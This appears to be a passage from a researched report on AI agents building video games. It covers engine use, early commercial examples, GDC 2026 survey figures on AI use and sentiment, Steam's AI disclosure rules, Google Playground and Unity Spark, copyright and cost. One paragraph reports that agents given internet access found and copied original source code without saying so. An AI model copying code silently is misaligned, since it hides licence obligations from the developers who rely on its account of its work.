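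Most tests of agents use the Godot engine, but few developers in the same survey mainly used it. Unreal was the main engine for 42% of them and Unity for 30%. Even at newer independent studios, only 11% mainly used Godot. Many large studios have their own engines, which a model can't have learned from public code.

Willison's long work on *Battle Drones* suggests that an agent can maintain a small game through hundreds of changes. However, when Claude improved Toumbourou's game, it threw away most of the old code. This did no harm because the game had no customers, but rewriting a game that is on sale can break existing saves, mods and translations.

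### Agent-made games that earned money

The best-known early success was free to play. In February 2025 Pieter Levels, a programmer with a large following on X, used the coding tool Cursor to make a simple multiplayer flight simulator for the browser. Within weeks he reported that it was earning money at a rate of $1 million a year, mostly from in-game advertising. That rate was based on a few weeks of intense publicity and may not have lasted a year. The advertisers were also paying for the attention Levels attracted, so the revenue is weak evidence that players would buy the game.

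The following month, Levels announced a game jam, a contest to make a game quickly, in which AI had to write at least 80% of the code. It drew more than 1,000 entries, which suggests that many people could now get a game running. It doesn't show how many could sell one, because entries had to be free and run in a browser, so nobody had to produce ten hours of content or support customers after launch. The winners were also a small selection and may not represent the typical entry.

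Most of the more impressive games of late 2026 have also been free, including Willison's four and Toumbourou's. Few games on sale come with a public account of what an agent made, how long people worked, what everything cost and how buyers reacted. Nobody can therefore say how often agent-made games sell or whether buyers ask for refunds.

Some agent-made games may be on sale without the public knowing how they were made. One game designer said in the survey, "I don't tell anyone how I use AI, for fear of backlash." Developers with that fear may keep quiet about a success, but those who sell AI tools or courses have a reason to publicise theirs. The public examples could therefore make such successes seem rarer or more common than they are.

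Model fees are probably a small part of the cost of making a game. An engineer spent 6 to 14 hours on each of Dong and colleagues' reference games, which would cost $300 to $700 at an assumed wage of $50 an hour. Claude Opus 5.5's browser games in Rašić's collection each cost less than $15 in model fees. The games were different, but even at five times that price, the model would have cost less than the engineer.

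### More AI in the code than in the art

The Game Developers Conference surveyed more than 2,300 people in the industry for its 2026 report and found that 36% used generative AI at work (GDC, 2026). The share was 30% at game studios and 58% at publishers, support companies and marketing firms. The table shows what these users did with it. The last column multiplies their answers by 36% to estimate the share of everyone surveyed who used it for each purpose.

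| Use | Among AI users | Among everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Research or brainstorming | 81% | 29% |
| Help with code | 47% | 17% |
| Prototypes | 35% | 13% |
| Making assets | 19% | 7% |
| Features that players use | 5% | 2% |

In the survey, using AI for help with code was more than twice as common as using it to make assets. Many of the people surveyed don't write code or draw, so these figures don't measure what share of programmers or artists use AI.

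The figures are also old for such a fast-moving subject. Respondents took the survey in late 2025, before any of the models that now lead the tests came out. The list of tools didn't include Claude Code, though several people wrote it in. The share who use AI for code is probably higher now.

The share of respondents who thought generative AI was bad for the industry, however, rose from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, when only 7% thought it was good. Artists were the most critical, at 64%, but 59% of programmers agreed. Executives and business staff were more favourable, though only 19% saw a positive effect. Respondents' main objections were the source of the training data, energy use and lost jobs (28% had lost a job in the previous two years), so their hostility doesn't measure how well the tools work.

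Some developers use AI for code but refuse to put its pictures or sounds in their games. A solo developer in Washington State wrote that they couldn't compete without some AI, but added, "I refuse to use any AI output as in-game assets." An audio director in New York said that nothing AI-generated at their studio reached players. About one in six respondents worked at a company that banned generative AI, while about one in 16 said their company required it.

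AI-generated art and code are probably treated differently partly because players can see a strange hand in a painting but can't tell who wrote the code for a jump. A developer who uses agents for code and pays an artist therefore gets much of the saving in programming time with less risk of putting off customers.

### What Steam asks developers to disclose

Since January 2024, Valve, which runs Steam, has required developers to disclose AI-generated content, and Steam shows their disclosures to buyers. Developers must also promise that the content doesn't break the law or infringe anyone's rights. If a game generates content with AI while it runs, developers must explain how they will stop it from producing anything illegal.

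Valve reworded its form in January 2026 to make clear that the question covers content that players experience, such as art, sound, writing and translation, and not tools that help developers work more efficiently. A game with code written by an agent and art made by people may therefore carry no notice.

Steam's AI notices are a poor way to count agent-made games, because they cover games with a single generated background and may now omit games written entirely by an agent. In July 2025, Totally Human Media counted about 7,800 Steam games with a notice, or 7% of the catalogue. Among games released that year, the share was about a fifth.

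Even small amounts of AI art can hurt a game. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* because its studio had used generative AI during development. The studio said a few placeholder textures had reached the released game by mistake, and it had replaced them within days. The game had already sold millions of copies, so it kept its audience despite losing the prizes. A developer without an established audience may have more to lose from such a dispute.

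### Google's Playground and Unity Spark

On 7 October 2026, Google opened Playground, an experimental platform for creating, playing and sharing games (Karimzadehgan, 2026, *Introducing Playground*). Users describe a game in a chat window and ask for changes, such as a double jump. Li (2026), in *Google Labs announces 'Playground' for prompt-based game creation*, reported that it combines a custom harness with Google's Gemini models, Nano Banana for images and Lyria for music.

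In Google's game-building experiment, users can start from a familiar type of game, such as racing or trivia, or from scratch. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's latest experiment lets you build games with just an idea*, described the result as a playable demo. The games run in a browser and have leaderboards, and some types support multiplayer. At launch, adults in the United States could play the games, and Google was rolling out the creation tools to them in stages, based on their subscription.

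Unity announced a companion tool called Spark on the same day. It also makes browser games from prompts, but builds them with characters, scenery and sounds from Unity's Asset Store. Unity's chief executive, Matt Bromberg, said that Spark "isn't about 'one-shotting'" and that copying an existing game doesn't make anyone a great designer. He described the aim as "something worth working on, polishing, and sharing" (Takahashi, 2026, *Google Playground and Unity Spark will enable creators to easily generate 3D*). Bromberg thus accepts that the first version isn't enough, though he was promoting a product the public couldn't yet try.

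The companies' own material is weak evidence of quality. The moving pictures on Google Labs' *Playground* page carry the note "Screen images simulated". Google also chose the page's sample games, which include a platform game set in the clouds and a turn-based tank battle, but visitors can at least play these and judge for themselves.

Eric Hal Schwartz tried Playground two days after its launch. In TechRadar's *I made two games with Google's new AI game generator*, he reported that both took only minutes. He was impressed, but doubted that he would want to play them and didn't think developers needed to worry yet. Because Schwartz can't program, his games are a fair test of the promise that anybody can make a game in minutes, but they can't show what a patient user could achieve.

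Spark had a rougher reception. *Unity Spark Promises To Let You Vibe Code Your 'Dream Game'* (Walker, 2026), an opinion piece for the games site Kotaku, mocked its launch video, in which the "dream game" was called *Space Corridor*. Walker was judging an advertisement rather than the tool itself. According to Mobilegamer.biz's *Unity Spark, the firm’s AI game-making tool, is now in closed beta* (2026), the tool was open only by invitation or, for American users, through Playground on 2 December, so outsiders have had little time to test it.

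Google had run a similar trial before, covered in Engadget's *YouTube is letting creators make playable games with a Gemini 3 tool* (2025), in which selected video makers built very small games from prompts. Creative Bloq judged in *You can now play AI generated games in YouTube* that the results could hardly compete with the best independent games. Gemini has improved since then, but Schwartz had much the same doubts.

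### A lower standard for shared games

Games on Playground don't need to meet the standard of a sold game, because a player who dislikes one loses a minute and no money. The platform also handles parts of a release by hosting the game, providing leaderboards and giving creators an audience. Browser games don't need console approval, and a game made as a joke for a few friends doesn't need hours of content or translation into other languages.

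Some requirements apply to free games as well as paid ones. A game shouldn't crash on a phone, and its screen should be readable to players who can't tell red from green. Copying someone else's characters can infringe copyright even if the game is free. Multiplayer games may also need protection against cheating and abuse.

If a million people share games on the platform, AI will have made game creation more popular, much as phone cameras did for video. But because the platform's standard is lower, that success wouldn't show that the games could compete in a shop. Silva (2026), in *Google announces Playground AI for prompt-based game creation*, reported that Google was keeping them out of its Android app shop for the time being.

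Unity has a business reason to support making games from prompts. An analyst quoted in Slashdot's *Google, Unity Launch Platform To Create Video Games From Prompts* (2026) thought its partnership with Google could reduce fears that AI will make Unity's main software less necessary. He saw little medium-term risk to Roblox, because people go there to play with friends.

### Who owns a generated game?

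Ready-made assets with a clear licence solve one legal problem, since the developer knows where they came from. But Unity caused a dispute over consent when it included Asset Store creators in Spark, its generative AI platform, unless they opted out. In *Unity opting Asset Store creators into new generative AI platform by default*, Kerr (2026) quoted one creator who was "firmly against AI" and objected to the use of their assets. In November Unity bought Synty Studios, which had made more than 70,000 assets in a simple, blocky style, to supply Spark, as Kerr (2026) reported in *Unity acquires low-poly asset creator Synty Studios to feed its generative AI*. Buying the studio avoids the consent problem for those assets, but people who buy games may still recognise the same trees and knights in many of them.

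Developers also may not own the material they generate. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that a prompt alone doesn't normally make someone the author of the result, even if they revise the prompt many times. A developer who generates a picture of a hero from a prompt may therefore be unable to stop a rival from using it.

The Office does accept copyright in the parts a person contributes, such as changes to an image, a creative arrangement of generated pieces, or the person's own drawing if it remains visible in the output. Toumbourou's nephew may therefore have a better claim to the bosses he drew than a developer would to bosses invented by a model. A developer who plans to sell sequels or toys has good reason to have a person design the main characters.

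Generated games can also infringe copyright. In the United States, copyright protects the way a game expresses its ideas but not its rules. In 2012 a federal court found that *Mino*, a phone game, infringed the copyright in *Tetris* because it copied the look of the pieces and the playing field too closely, even though its makers had written their own code. The prompts in *AAAWorld* borrowed only a game's mechanics, so they carried less risk of infringement than a prompt that simply asks for *Tetris*.

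Agents can also copy code without telling anyone. Most of the agents that Che and colleagues gave internet access found the original source code of their projects. Some open-source licences let a developer sell a game containing the licensed code only if buyers can also get the game's source code. Copied code poses little risk in a family game such as Toumbourou's, but a developer would need to trace every copied file before selling a game. This is much easier if the agent records where each file came from as it works.

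### Was the first version ever the expensive part?

People who think the gap is closing point to what a person and an agent can do together. Engineers working with agents made nearly faultless small games for Dong and colleagues. Willison, after meeting several others with similar experiences, wrote that building games that play well was now "shockingly easy" and that the new challenge was finding new and delightful ideas. A solo developer no longer has to choose between learning to program and hiring a programmer. One developer in Germany told the GDC survey that AI was fair to use for work beyond the reach of one person and a few freelancers, because not making the game at all would be worse.

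The opposing view is that a prototype always took little work compared with a finished game. Game jams produced playable games in a weekend long before language models, and most of them never went on sale. Ben James, the founder of Atlas, which sells AI tools to studios, said in WN Hub's *Google introduces new AI cloud tools aimed at enhancing game development* that typing a prompt and getting an output is useful for exploration "but falters in production". He was selling an alternative, in which agents follow a studio's usual production steps, but his claim is supported by Dong and colleagues' test of agents working alone, in which most projects opened but few reached an ending.

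Simple arithmetic shows what the disagreement is about. If agents speed up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*, the share of the original cost that remains is:

(1 − f) + f/s

Suppose the first playable version accounts for 10% of a game's cost. Even if an agent makes it for free, 90% remains. If agents instead halve the time needed for half of the whole project, the cost falls to 75%. Agents can therefore save more money by moderately speeding up work throughout a project than by making the first playable version for free.

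Large language models already do well at some of the work that remains once a game is playable, such as fixing bugs that somebody has listed, but they have more trouble with unlisted faults and balance. A developer still needs people to play the whole game, which takes more hours the longer the game is. Ten people who each play a ten-hour game once take 100 hours, and they may have to start again after a large change.

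The view that the gap is closing is therefore most convincing for short, original games made by one or two people. These games need less content and testing, and a buyer who pays $3 expects less than one who pays $70. For a long game on several consoles, or one with online play, the evidence suggests that most of the cost remains. To compare fairly, researchers could have similar teams release the same game with and without agents, and record their hours, costs and reviews for a year after launch.

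Games may not become cheaper to make even if agents save a lot of work. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Google Cloud unveils autonomous AI agents as next phase of game development* (2026), Google's cloud division estimated that studios' development costs had risen about 90% since 2017. Google was selling agents as a remedy, so it had an incentive to give a high figure. But costs still rose over those years even though game engines improved a great deal. Studios that save time on code may spend it on larger worlds and better animation to keep up with competitors, who will have the same agents.
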